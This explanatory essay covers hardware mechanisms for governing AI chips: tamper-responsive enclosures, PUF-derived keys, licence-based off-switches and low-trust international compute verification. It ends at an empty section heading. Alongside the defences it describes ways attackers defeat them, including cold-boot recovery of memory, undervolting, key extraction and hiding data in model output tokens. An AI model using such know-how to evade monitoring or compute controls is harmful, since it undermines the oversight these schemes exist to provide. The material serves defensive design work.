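Petrie and Aarne want to put comparable barriers around AI accelerators. In their design, a guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure prevents anyone from tampering with the processor or the accelerator.

How the enclosure should respond to a breach depends on what the developer has promised. If the developer only has to prove what its chips have done so far, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, because an inspector can reject records from a damaged device. A promise about future use is harder to secure, because an overt adversary could break the enclosure, disable the guarantee processor and carry on training. To prevent this, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator permanently before the attacker can bypass the rules or extract a key.

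The enclosure could detect a breach by measuring the resistance or capacitance (ability to hold charge) of a conductor that snakes through its walls, as in the IBM card. It could also fill its interior with radio waves and detect changes in how they reflect, although researchers had tested only metallic probes on the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite. Petrie and Aarne recommend spreading sensors around the enclosure and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot defeat the system by disabling one part. A battery would keep the sensors working during power cuts and transport.

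To protect against theft, the device should respond to a breach by deleting all data and keys. Petrie and Aarne add that someone has to find out about the breach, or the owner may put a compromised accelerator back into service. They suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that staff investigate any device that misses one. Deleting the keys may not be enough to prevent forbidden use, so their options for that case include physically destroying the chip.

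Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, a talk on the same family of designs, combines the two aims in one requirement. An attacker can always crush a machine or slice it open, but the machine should then "fail bricked", with no accessible data and no further use as a computer. Dalrymple breaks the design into six components:

- a perimeter with sensors for thermal, mechanical, kinetic and electrical intrusion;
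- generators of ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise, to mask any signals that leak out;
- a mechanism that disables the processor when the sensors detect tampering;
- a secure processor that blocks any code the rules do not permit;
- a channel that delivers new, authenticated rules, perhaps every ten minutes;
- encrypted links to other devices.

For the disabling mechanism, Dalrymple suggests burying large numbers of electronic fuses between layers of material whose physical properties generate the keys to the memory. Cutting in to reach the fuses would damage the layers and lose the keys.

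Dalrymple is more confident about eliminating software bugs than about resisting physical attack, but argues that the latter should be possible because any volume has a surface, signals weaken with distance, and a designer should be able to list and block every way information could get out. This is a reasonable argument that no law of physics forbids a secure enclosure, but it does not help much with the practical difficulty of making the list complete. Smith and Weingart, who had built such a device, wrote that no provably tamper-proof system exists and expected a continuing race between designers and attackers. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably compromise the best enclosures now available, and that the cost of compromising each device is difficult to estimate. That cost matters mainly for restrictions on use, since a thief of weights needs to compromise only one device.

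"Fail bricked" is also harder to achieve with key erasure than it appears. Erasing the only key on a device makes its copy of the weights useless to a thief, but a processor is useful to anyone who can start it. To brick a processor by erasing a key, the designer has to encrypt something it cannot run without, such as its firmware. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the firmware once, perhaps from a rogue employee of the manufacturer, could use it to unlock every device. Encrypting each chip's calibration settings would help only until the attacker learned how to recalibrate a chip.

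### How a device regenerates a key it has not stored

Battery-backed memory has to stay powered from manufacture to disposal, even if the device is in use for only a fraction of that time. If the battery fails, the keys are lost. A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need for a battery by measuring random manufacturing variations and calculating the key from them whenever the device needs it.

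The most familiar kind uses the chip's own static memory. When a memory cell receives power, it settles at 0 or 1, and tiny mismatches between its transistors make most cells settle the same way each time. The pattern differs from chip to chip. A few cells are undecided, however, and temperature and age can change others, whereas a cryptographic key is useless if even one bit is wrong. The manufacturer therefore measures the PUF once, in a step called enrolment, and stores some helper data that lets the device correct later errors. After that the device goes through the same steps each time it starts:

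1. It measures the PUF and gets a slightly noisy version of the enrolled pattern.
2. It uses the helper data and an error-correcting code to recover the original pattern.
3. It derives a key from the pattern, usually by hashing it.
4. It uses the key to decrypt whatever it needs.
5. It erases the pattern and the key from its working memory.

A toy example shows how helper data can be public without giving away the key. Suppose three memory cells read 101 at enrolment, and the manufacturer wants them to encode the secret bit 1. It writes the secret three times, as 111, and compares this with the reading position by position, recording 0 where the digits match and 1 where they differ:

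helper data = 101 ⊕ 111 = 010.

Later the third cell flips and the device reads 100. Combining the new reading with the helper data gives

100 ⊕ 010 = 110.

Two of the three digits are 1, so the device decodes the secret as 1. Someone who sees only the helper data, 010, learns that the original reading was either 101 or 010, so the secret bit could still be 1 or 0. The correction has used up two of the three bits of randomness. Practical codes are more efficient, but they also need more raw randomness than the final key contains.

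A silicon PUF has one advantage over a key in fuses, which is that an attacker who images the unpowered chip with a microscope finds no stored bits to copy. But as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out, a PUF in static memory does not protect the rest of the chip against tampering. An attacker can remove the lid, attach probes elsewhere and switch the chip on, and the memory cells will still produce the right key.

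### Tying the key to the barrier

An enclosure PUF fixes this by measuring the barrier itself. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) studies an 18.5 by 9 centimetre foil envelope that wraps around a circuit board. Its two layers of 16 copper electrodes cross each other with an insulator between them, and small irregularities in the copper change the capacitance at each crossing. The circuit inside the envelope measures 128 differences between these capacitances. Those differences contain an estimated maximum of 560 bits of randomness.

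The device derives a key-encryption key from these measurements, which it uses only to decrypt the other keys. A hole 300 micrometres wide destroys two of the electrodes and removes 80 bits of randomness from the measurements. An attacker who had to guess all 80 bits would face 2⁸⁰ possibilities, and a computer testing a trillion per second would take about 38,000 years to try them all.

Error correction helps the attacker somewhat in practice, because it repairs damage from a drill as readily as damage from noise. The designer wants it to tolerate heat, humidity and ageing but not holes. On a related cover for circuit boards, Garb and colleagues found that the measured values varied from place to place with a standard deviation of 30 femtofarads (a femtofarad is 10⁻¹⁵ farads), while electrical noise had a standard deviation of only 1.7. Temperature was a bigger problem than noise, shifting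 some values by as much as 20 femtofarads between 20 °C and 60 °C, even after the circuit had subtracted the average of each group of electrodes. Accelerators run much hotter than a bank's security module, so it would probably be harder to make their covers tolerate heat and still detect holes.

Garb and colleagues addressed the problem with a wiretap code, which mixes extra randomness into the encoded secret. A device with mildly noisy measurements can still recover the key, but an attacker whose measurements have large gaps learns almost nothing. In simulation, their version gave 100 bits of security from a 306-bit secret, meaning an attacker would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ guesses.

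Later theoretical work suggests that a strong enclosure needs many more measurements. In *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, Maringer and Hiller (2025) calculated that one practical scenario requires at least 459 measurements, each sorted into one of eight intervals, to reach 128 bits of security. This is more than three times as many as the envelope provides. They also showed that 1,400 are sufficient even when an attacker learns all but 18 or 36 per cent of the values, depending on the type of attacker. The usual methods for handling helper data can also leak information about the key, and Maringer and Hiller proved that schemes already in use could not reach the required security levels without such a leak.

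A drawback of this approach is that key reconstruction can fail. Maringer and Hiller give typical targets of less than one failure in a million reconstructions, or in a billion. If 100,000 accelerators each restarted once a day, a rate of one in a million would mean a failed start about every ten days. That seems manageable, since a second measurement might succeed.

### The limits of an enclosure PUF

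Petrie and Aarne are cautious about relying on a PUF alone because regenerating the key may take seconds, whereas an active sensor can respond in about a millisecond. The envelope's measurement circuit needs 50 milliseconds to read all 128 values, even before error correction, so repeatedly regenerating the key would be a slow way to detect a drill. Designs usually combine the two methods. The device measures the enclosure at start-up to obtain its key, then uses the same circuitry to monitor the enclosure continuously and erases the key if it detects a change.

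The key is also an ordinary number while the device uses it. An attacker might read it from internal wires and registers with microscopic probes, or by shining a laser on the working transistors to observe their voltages. A "strong" PUF has enough randomness to generate many keys, so the device need not expose the same one repeatedly. But this does not help much with stored data, because the device has to regenerate the same key each time it decrypts the same file. Petrie and Aarne instead suggest arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach the relevant wires without first destroying the PUF.

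The PUF does not fully satisfy a strict reading of the exposure assumption, because the copper pattern remains in the enclosure when the power is off, and so, in a sense, does the key. An attacker who could measure the pattern from outside with enough precision, and without damaging it, could calculate the key. The copper shielding on both sides of the envelope should make such a measurement difficult, but a random key in battery-backed memory is permanently gone once the device has properly erased it. Designers who choose the PUF accept a weaker guarantee so that they can do without a battery.

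### A worked key hierarchy

Suppose an accelerator has an enclosure PUF and keeps an encrypted model on a nearby disk. Let K₁ be the key that the device derives from the enclosure, K₂ its root key and K₃ the weight key, which encrypts the model's weights. Write E(K, x) for x encrypted under K. The permanent storage then contains only the helper data and

E(K₁, K₂), E(K₂, K₃), E(K₃, weights).

At start-up the device measures the enclosure, calculates K₁, decrypts K₂ and erases K₁. It uses K₂ to decrypt K₃, and K₃ to load the weights into its HBM. It can then erase K₂ and K₃ too if it has no other use for them. It keeps the wrapped copies so that it can repeat the process at the next start-up.

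The layers make the scheme easier to manage. If the manufacturer replaces a damaged enclosure, it only has to rewrap the root key under the new K₁. If the owner installs a new model, only the weight key changes. The drawback, as with any wrapped keys, is that K₁ can be used to decrypt everything else.

The table below shows what a thief could get in four situations. It assumes that the HBM holds plaintext.

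| Situation | If the defences work | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Running, enclosure intact | Encrypted traffic | Keys and weights, through leaked signals or a probe that the sensors miss |
| Powered off, enclosure intact | Wrapped keys, encrypted weights and a working device | K₁, if the thief can measure the enclosure without damaging it; traces of the weights, if the thief reaches the HBM soon after power-off |
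| Opened | Encrypted data only, since the damaged enclosure now gives the wrong K₁ | Whatever the device had not yet erased, or all the keys if error correction repairs the damage |
| Undervolted | A halted chip | Possibly control of the device, if the voltage dip makes it accept false firmware |

Even when every defence works, a thief can take the whole powered-off machine and plug it in somewhere else. Because the enclosure is still intact, the device regenerates K₁ and loads the model as usual. The thief may well be able to use the model, even if they can't copy the weights. The owner can prevent this by keeping part of K₃ on a server elsewhere and releasing it only after checking where the device is and who has it. Some of the security then depends on the sort of key service that cloud customers already use.

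Under IBM's rules, undervolting puts the device into reset but does not erase its keys. This is safe only if the reset takes effect before the processor starts making errors. A very short dip might cause an error without triggering the low-voltage detector, so the device also needs a sensor for brief disturbances.

Some alarms, such as one from a radiation sensor, leave the enclosure undamaged. After such an alarm, the device erases its working keys, but the thief can restart it, and the intact enclosure will produce K₁ again. For every alarm to be final, the device must also erase the wrapped copy of K₂ from permanent storage.

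### The timing condition

Any design that erases secrets during an attack has to finish before the attacker gets to them. If the clock starts when the attacker first disturbs something that a sensor can detect, the condition is

t(sense) + t(erase) < t(reach).

Here t(sense) is the time until the alarm, t(erase) is the time from the alarm until the secret is beyond recovery, and t(reach) is the time until the attacker can read the secret or stop the erasure.

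"Beyond recovery" is a stricter requirement than "switched off". A circuit can disconnect a memory's power within a microsecond, but at −20 °C the contents can last for seconds, and t(erase) has to include those seconds. This is why the 4758 erased its keys when the temperature approached the range in which memory keeps its contents without power. Otherwise, an attacker could have slowed the erasure by cooling the card before drilling into it.

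The condition also assumes that the attacker triggers a sensor. Someone who slowly wears away the epoxy and bridges the sensing wires may never trigger one, and then faster erasure would not help. The 4758 defended against this kind of attack with conductors that were hard to find.

For a key, the erasure itself can be very quick, since a typical one is 32 bytes long. The weights are a bigger problem. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which it can write at about 3 trillion bytes per second. Overwriting all of it would therefore take at least

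80 × 10⁹ / (3 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.027 seconds.

With a millisecond for sensing, the total is about 28 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to drill through an enclosure and attach a probe by hand. But the attacker may not need to work that fast, because overwriting the HBM requires a working processor and a lot of power throughout, and cutting the supply would interrupt it. According to Anderson, modern memory of this general type keeps its contents for several seconds after power-off, and for longer when cold. An attacker who cut the power and chilled the package at the same time might be able to recover a large part of the model.

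A designer could provide a battery or capacitor large enough to power the overwriting until it finishes, or could encrypt the HBM under a random key that the chip generates at every start and never stores elsewhere. Encryption would take up some of the chip's capacity, but the alarm would only have to destroy the 32-byte key, and a simple circuit like the 4758's could do that without the processor.

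## The view that the chip should hold no secret worth extracting

A designer can make sure that nothing on the chip is useful to an attacker, even one who reads all of it, instead of protecting secrets with guarded buildings or secure enclosures. The chip then has nothing to erase, so it needs no battery while it is in a warehouse or a lorry.

Two recent proposals apply this idea extensively. One builds a licensing system into the chip, and the other lets rival states check each other's use of AI chips without trusting each other's hardware.

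### Secrecy and integrity

The approach relies on public-key cryptography, in which keys come in pairs. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. NIST's draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) requires every key to be protected against undetected changes. Private keys must also be kept secret, but public keys generally do not need to be.

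According to NIST, a key's integrity may need protection only while the key is in use, but its confidentiality may need protection until somebody destroys the key. An owner could therefore sell a retired chip to a scrap dealer if it holds only public keys, but a chip with a private key in its fuses may remain a risk until somebody shreds it.

An attacker who reads a private key from one chip can copy it to any number of machines, even if extracting it destroys the chip. Altering a public key affects only the chip that holds it, and the attacker has to leave that chip in working order. Because the exposure assumption covers only reading, a designer who removes every secret still has to consider what an attacker could change while the defences are off.

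### One licence cycle

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, applies this view to stolen and smuggled accelerators. Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown, shielded place, so Petrie's chip stops working unless it keeps receiving permission from an authority, such as a regulator or a group of states.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition, or a switch that sends data left or right according to the first bit of its address. The block also keeps a count, the usage allowance, of how many more operations it may perform. One cycle goes as follows:

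1. The chip powers on. The block's allowance starts at zero, so its function is off.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random number, called a nonce, from electrical noise in a small ring of logic gates.
3. Other circuits on the chip collect the nonces from all the blocks and pass them to the chip's owner, who sends them to the authority.
4. If the authority approves, it signs each nonce with its private key. The result is a licence for that nonce only.
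5. The owner returns the licences to the chip, which delivers each one to the right block.
6. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, and checks that the licence matches its current nonce.
7. If both checks succeed, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for each operation and stops at zero unless a new licence has arrived.

Even if everything outside the block is hostile, including the owner and the circuits that carry the messages, it can lose or delay a licence but cannot forge one.

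The blocks would take up little of the chip. Checking a signature requires about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. As a share of the H100's 80 billion transistors, 10,000 blocks come to

(10,000 × 40,000) / (80 × 10⁹) = 0.5 per cent.

### What the key and the nonce have to guarantee

An attacker with a good enough microscope could trace every wire in a block and learn the public key. They would gain nothing, because the key can only check licences. Measuring the block's power use or radio emissions would fail for the same reason.

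Altering the key would be much more useful to an attacker, who could replace it with their own public key and sign licences for that chip indefinitely. Petrie therefore puts the key in mask ROM, memory whose contents the factory fixes in the circuit pattern. Writing the key into one-time memory after manufacture would let someone write the wrong one, by accident or on purpose.

The nonce is not secret either, but it has to be new each time. If a block ever repeated a nonce, the owner could reuse the old licence. Suppose a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks, receive two licences per block per day for five years. The authority then issues

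10⁶ × 10³ × 2 × 365 × 5 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹² licences.

There are 2¹²⁸ possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier licence is about 10⁻²⁶. (Petrie's total is ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic, but the risk is negligible either way.)

The nonce should also be unpredictable. An owner who could work out next year's nonces could get licences for them now and use them after losing permission. It is hard to verify that a random number generator works properly, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of noise and adding some blocks that use a counter instead. Each counter block would form its nonce by joining its identity number to a count that advances permanently with each licence. Five years of daily licences would need about 2,000 bits of one-time memory. But writing those bits takes a high voltage from outside the block, and an attacker who cut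 it off might be able to stop the count. The authority would also have to refuse requests for counts that are not yet due.

### Getting round the blocks

An attacker who cannot forge licences can try to make the blocks work without them. Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs to succeed only once. Petrie tries to reverse this by making the attacker defeat most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. The security transistors would sit right beside those functions, and Petrie expects modern chips' features to be too small for most circuit-editing tools.

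Thousands of copies of one circuit are not fully independent, though, because they would share any design error and a disturbance in the power supply could reach many of them at once. Petrie would vary the timing of the checks from block to block and mix several designs that rely on different cryptography. Somebody would also have to audit the layout for any useful path through the chip that avoids the blocks.

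The design can be useful without being perfect. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project, with a budget of perhaps $1 billion, from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. An attacker who spent a year defeating the blocks on one accelerator would gain the use of only that accelerator.

Having no secrets also makes the chips easier to audit. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. If the blocks contain only public keys, even a rival state's inspectors could do this without learning how to unlock the other chips.

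### When a block does store a secret

Quantum computers may one day forge common kinds of digital signature, and experts are still reviewing the replacements. Petrie therefore proposes adding some blocks that share a secret with the authority. In one version, each block has a 256-bit key in one-time memory. Every block should have a different key, so that someone who reads one key cannot use it to unlock many blocks.

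An off-switch can tolerate some kinds of readout that would ruin attestation. If each chip has unique keys and a thief has to grind the chip away to read them, the stolen off-switch keys fit only a chip that no longer works. A stolen attestation key would still be useful, because the thief could sign with it on any computer. Unique keys therefore protect an off-switch well unless somebody can read them without destroying the chip.

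Petrie's other version uses no cryptography at all. The block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 that the licence must contain. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, one a month with some to spare, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who had recorded them all would then know about 25 of the 50 bits in a typical request, leaving

2²⁵ ≈ 34 million

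possible combinations. At one guess per second, trying them all would take about a year.

That estimate is too generous if the attacker can keep asking for new nonces. By chance, about one nonce in 6,500 would require 12 unknown bits or fewer, which leaves at most 4,096 combinations. If each nonce and each guess took one second, the attack would take hours. The designer could fix this by requiring more bits in each licence, which needs more storage, or by strictly limiting how often a block issues a new nonce.

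### The authority's key

The main design still depends on a secret, but the authority holds it. This private key can unlock every chip that carries the matching public key. Petrie would keep it in certified hardware security modules, the same family of devices as the IBM 4758, and require several parties to cooperate to use it. The key therefore still has to stay inside an intact, powered enclosure, but a few such enclosures in vaults are much easier to look after than one around every accelerator.

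Theft of the private key would be hard to repair, because the matching public key is part of each chip's wiring and can't be replaced. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys to limit the damage. Losing the private key would be as bad, since the chips would stop for good once their allowances ran out. The authority would therefore need backups in several places, which would give thieves more targets.

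### Checking a rival without a shared trusted chip

When two states agree to limit their use of AI, each may also suspect that the other's chips are designed to give false reports. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way to check compliance that doesn't require a chip both sides trust. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies risks from advanced AI.

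Cankaya doubts that inspecting chips would be enough. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering the impurities that control how its silicon conducts, without adding a gate or changing the layout. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account they failed with all but extremely simple chips.

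In Cankaya's design, the host is the state whose data centre is under inspection, and the inspecting state is its rival. The checks work like this:

1. Splitters on the optical fibres into and out of a group of AI servers send a copy of all traffic to devices called network taps, which the inspecting state relies on.
2. The taps compute hashes of the traffic and send out nothing else. They do not even add the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message.
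3. Another splitter gives the host a copy of the outgoing hashes. The host recomputes them from its own record of the traffic to confirm that the taps are sending only hashes.
4. The host keeps the traffic and a list of what it says the servers were doing.
5. Later, the inspecting state picks some hashes at random. The host has to supply the matching data to an isolated room on its own premises.
6. At least three sets of computers in the room, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and repeat the declared work.
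7. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree.

The hashes hold the host to its record, since it cannot feasibly find different data that gives the same hash.

The host might still worry that a tap could hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. So the host converts the tap's output to an electrical signal and back to light, which removes anything hidden in the beam, and sends it on at times the host chooses. The inspecting state does not trust the host's converter, so a splitter sends a copy of the converted signal back to the tap for comparison.

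Both states need to trust only the parts that control where data can go, such as the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. If a proper examination would destroy a part, inspectors can swap it for a spare and take it to a laboratory.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a gateway that also cleans the traffic. It overwrites parts of network messages that the host could use for hidden signals, and for some of them it needs random numbers that neither state controls. Each state commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit. If one state commits to 1011 and the other to 0110, the result is

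1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101.

The result is random as long as at least one state chose its number at random.

### Why encrypted data stays inside too

Cankaya does not allow confidential data to leave the facility, "not even in encrypted form". This is the strictest exposure assumption in any of these designs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic let a model's owner store encrypted weights with a provider the owner does not trust. That is safe only while nobody steals the key or breaks the encryption. NIST advises organisations to assume that outsiders who had access to encrypted data may have kept a copy to decrypt later. A state that expects its rival to extract keys from chips has good reason to treat ciphertext as readable from the start.

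Hashes are safer to release because each is far too short to contain the traffic it represents, so no one could use a stolen key to recover that traffic. Someone who guessed the traffic exactly could confirm the guess by hashing it, but an exact guess is unlikely for large groups of messages.

The rule means that the inspecting state's computers must be located where the data is. They handle the host's model weights and customer records unencrypted, so the host must prevent leaks from them. The room might hold only three server racks, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data centre. But a room at every site creates many places where data could leak, whereas a few shared rooms would require moving the data. Cankaya leaves open which arrangement governments would accept. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme with special verification hardware in data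 centres and one data centre that both sides have verified. Both states would have to trust that shared facility, whereas under Cankaya's proposal each would trust its own computers.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data, could eventually remove the need for the inspecting state's computers in the room. They are still slow: Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process). That speed may be tolerable for checking a small random sample.

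### What the host could still hide

A host that broke the agreement would need to get the results of its undeclared work out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, once the gateway has cleaned the traffic, the largest remaining hiding place is the text that the AI models produce. Tiny rounding differences between the original computation and the repeat force the checkers to accept some variation. By choosing among the acceptable answers, the host could encode about 0.1 bits in each token. With 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second, this comes to

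200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures, by comparison, could carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

The estimate assumes that the host runs every GPU at full capacity and controls all the output. Even so, the leak is large enough that the design needs a repeat of the computation to match the original exactly. Cankaya argues this is possible if the host records the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together.

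Nobody has yet tested the full system. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration gateway would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *If you can't trust then verify*, an introduction to the idea for general readers, notes at Cankaya's request that many pieces still need extensive work.

### What public keys cannot do

A chip can do without secrets only if its job is to check something.

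| Task | What the chip must hold | What an attacker gains by reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Check a licence or a firmware signature | A public key | Nothing |
| Prove its identity to a distant party | A private key | The ability to pose as the chip |
| Sign records of its work | A private key | The ability to sign false records |
| Run an encrypted model | The decryption key, then the weights | The model |

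The off-switch therefore does not keep weights confidential. It stops a thief from computing with a stolen accelerator without a licence, but anyone who can read a working accelerator's memory can still copy the model.

With the main version of the off-switch, the authority also cannot tell which chip produced a nonce. A company with permission to run 1,000 accelerators could submit nonces from smuggled ones instead. The authority can limit total computing by limiting the number of licences, but it cannot choose which chips use them. The blocks with individual secret keys would solve this, because only the right block could accept a given licence, but an attacker might extract those keys. Petrie also suggests that future blocks could sign a log of the chip's work, which would require a private key.

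In principle, a chip could prove its identity without a secret if it contained a structure that nobody could copy and that responded to inputs faster than any computer could simulate it. Researchers have proposed such structures, but neither Petrie nor Cankaya relies on one.

Cankaya's design identifies machines by their location, since inspectors can follow the cable from a tap to the servers. The design therefore depends on the building being secure. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of the perimeter, of everyone who enters and of the devices they touch, with sensors for suspicious radio signals and sound. A hidden link over the power lines would bypass every tap. Cankaya and colleagues leave physical monitoring outside the scope of their gateway.

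Commercial confidential computing also depends on guarded buildings, but the operator employs the guards. Under Cankaya's plan, both states would keep watch. The guards would mostly look for extra cables and replaced devices, which are much easier to find than a probe inside a chip. A host that got past the guards could cheat at that site but would not gain a key that worked at other sites.

Even this design has some secrets in its devices, because each tap needs a private key to sign its hashes. The taps are in the host's building, and a host that extracted a key and took control of the outgoing link could sign hashes of invented traffic. Cankaya therefore treats signatures and seals as extra layers of defence, and relies on guards and surprise inspections to deter a host that does not want to be caught.

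## The view that some extraction is tolerable if tampering shows

Some designers doubt that any enclosure can keep out a state's laboratories, so their main defence is surprise inspections, which Cankaya uses as a backstop. They accept that someone may open a few chips and read the secrets inside, but they try to ensure that doing so leaves a mark. Any secret in an opened chip still counts as exposed. Inspectors who find a mark can retire the chip, revoke its keys and ask the owner for an explanation.

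Nuclear safeguards work in much the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot physically prevent a state from diverting uranium, but it counts material, visits sites, films them, takes environmental samples and studies satellite images, so a state that tries runs a serious risk of discovery.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper-evident enclosures for accelerators could be ready within one to three years. They estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras would take 2 to 10 person-years, partly because such an enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without being noticed. Suitable cameras may be harder to find. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that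 cameras built to the IAEA's standard are not commercially available. It suggests an ordinary security camera with a built-in security chip, but found no confirmation that the camera records the time and place in its images.

### What different attackers can do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, bases its argument for this standard on who would do the tampering, and describes three kinds of attacker.

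Commercial actors want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties. Ansari expects them to attack mainly the chip's logic, by loading altered firmware, rearranging their work so that monitoring software misclassifies it, or exploiting mistakes in the code that checks licences. Signed firmware and properly enforced start-up checks can in principle stop much of this.

Well-resourced non-state groups, working in countries that leave them alone, could attack some chips physically. They could use commercially available equipment to work out a key from a chip's power use or radio emissions, or to disturb its voltage and corrupt a licence check. Ansari is therefore doubtful about Petrie's off-switch. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that resisting such attacks takes extra circuitry, and the off-switch's small security blocks may not have room for it.

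States have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring, edit its circuits with a focused ion beam or reverse-engineer the whole design. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly afford to attack thousands of chips one by one this way. The more serious danger is a flaw planted during design, packaging or manufacture, which could affect an entire production run.

Ansari concludes that hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups. Against states, it only has to ensure that cheating leaves evidence inspectors can find later, either on the chip or as discrepancies in a registry.

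The claim about scale is plausible for attacks that must alter every chip, although Ansari gives no cost per chip. It is less reassuring about secrets, since a state that reads a key from one chip may be able to use it elsewhere. Tamper evidence also does little against a flaw planted before the chip leaves the factory, because nobody needs to break a seal to exploit it.

Petrie and Aarne warn that a state helping to design the enclosure might deliberately leave it vulnerable to a particular laser attack. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), suggests putting one bloc's enclosure inside another's. Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for its rival's chips, which would give it a good reason to build them well.

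### Deterring a covert adversary

The theory of cheats who fear discovery comes from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) studied parties who want to compute something together without revealing their data to each other. Earlier protocols either assumed that everyone would follow the instructions or were very slow because they protected against people who would do anything. They proposed a middle case, the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught.

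A protocol's deterrence factor, ε, is a number between 0 and 1. If an adversary's strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch the adversary with probability at least ε × p. In one protocol, one party prepares a scrambled version of the calculation, which it could rig to give a wrong result. To discourage this, the protocol makes it prepare ten copies. The other party opens nine at random to check them and uses the tenth. A party that rigs one copy escapes only if that copy is left unopened, so ε is 9/10.

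Cankaya condenses the idea into a rule. The threat of detection deters cheating when

P × C > G,

where P is the chance of getting caught, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the expected gain from cheating.

This form of the rule suits a cheat who keeps the gain even after detection. If detection also takes the gain away, the cheat enjoys it only with probability 1 − P, and a smaller penalty is enough:

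P × C > (1 − P) × G.

If P is 92 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 109 per cent of the gain when the cheater keeps the gain, but only about 9 per cent when the cheater loses it. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker kind of deterrence to letting a captured bank robber keep the money.

Cankaya concludes that defenders can deter a covert adversary by combining several imperfect detection methods until the risk is no longer worth taking. This is because a covert adversary has to stay hidden on every attempt, while an openly hostile attacker can keep trying until something works. However, Cankaya also notes that an attacker can practise in secret on a replica and use only the methods that have proved reliable.

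Engineers can make tampering more likely to be detected, but the consequences of detection depend mostly on politics. Even certain detection will not deter a state that expects no consequences. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce agreements on AI, covers detection but does not specify what response would deter a violation.

The accuser may also have to convince others. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, an honest party can detect cheating but cannot prove it to a judge. Asharov and Orlandi's *Calling Out Cheaters* (2012) added a certificate that the honest party can publish and nobody can forge to frame an innocent party. *Financially Backed Covert Security* adds a financial penalty, for settings where the parties are anonymous and have no reputation to lose. A broken seal is weaker evidence than such a certificate, because the owner can accuse the inspector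 of breaking it. Both sides would at least need to watch the examination.

### Past use and future use

Petrie and Aarne accept tamper evidence for checking past use but not for restricting future use. The difference depends on whether the owner still wants to look honest.

They treat a company under domestic regulation as a covert adversary. Fear of whistleblowers would probably restrict any tampering to a few trusted employees, although they note that dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. They also treat a state under a treaty that only verifies past use as covert, since it could instead break the treaty openly. Such a state might assign hundreds of specialists to the deception.

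If the treaty is meant to restrict future use, the state may later decide to break it openly. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of experts looking for weaknesses and then setting up a routine process to disable the controls on one accelerator after another. Seals would record these break-ins but wouldn't stop them. The record would still warn other states, but the warning is useful only if they can act in time.

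*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires the owner to switch the chips off if the available checks cannot give enough assurance. Inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that the chips stay off. This fallback needs the owner's cooperation, so it does not help against a state that has stopped complying. Switching the chips off also takes them outside their operating envelope. A designer who makes the exposure assumption would have to treat any keys still stored on them as known to the owner, and replace those keys before trusting the chips' reports again.

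Petrie and Aarne defend imperfect security by citing the Biological Weapons Convention, where they say impromptu inspections made secret violations harder. This is an odd precedent, because the convention has no inspection system of its own and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The nuclear comparison is better but has limits. Ansari points out that chips give off no radiation that a border detector could pick up, and that a state can copy stolen weights but not uranium.

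### An inspection worked through

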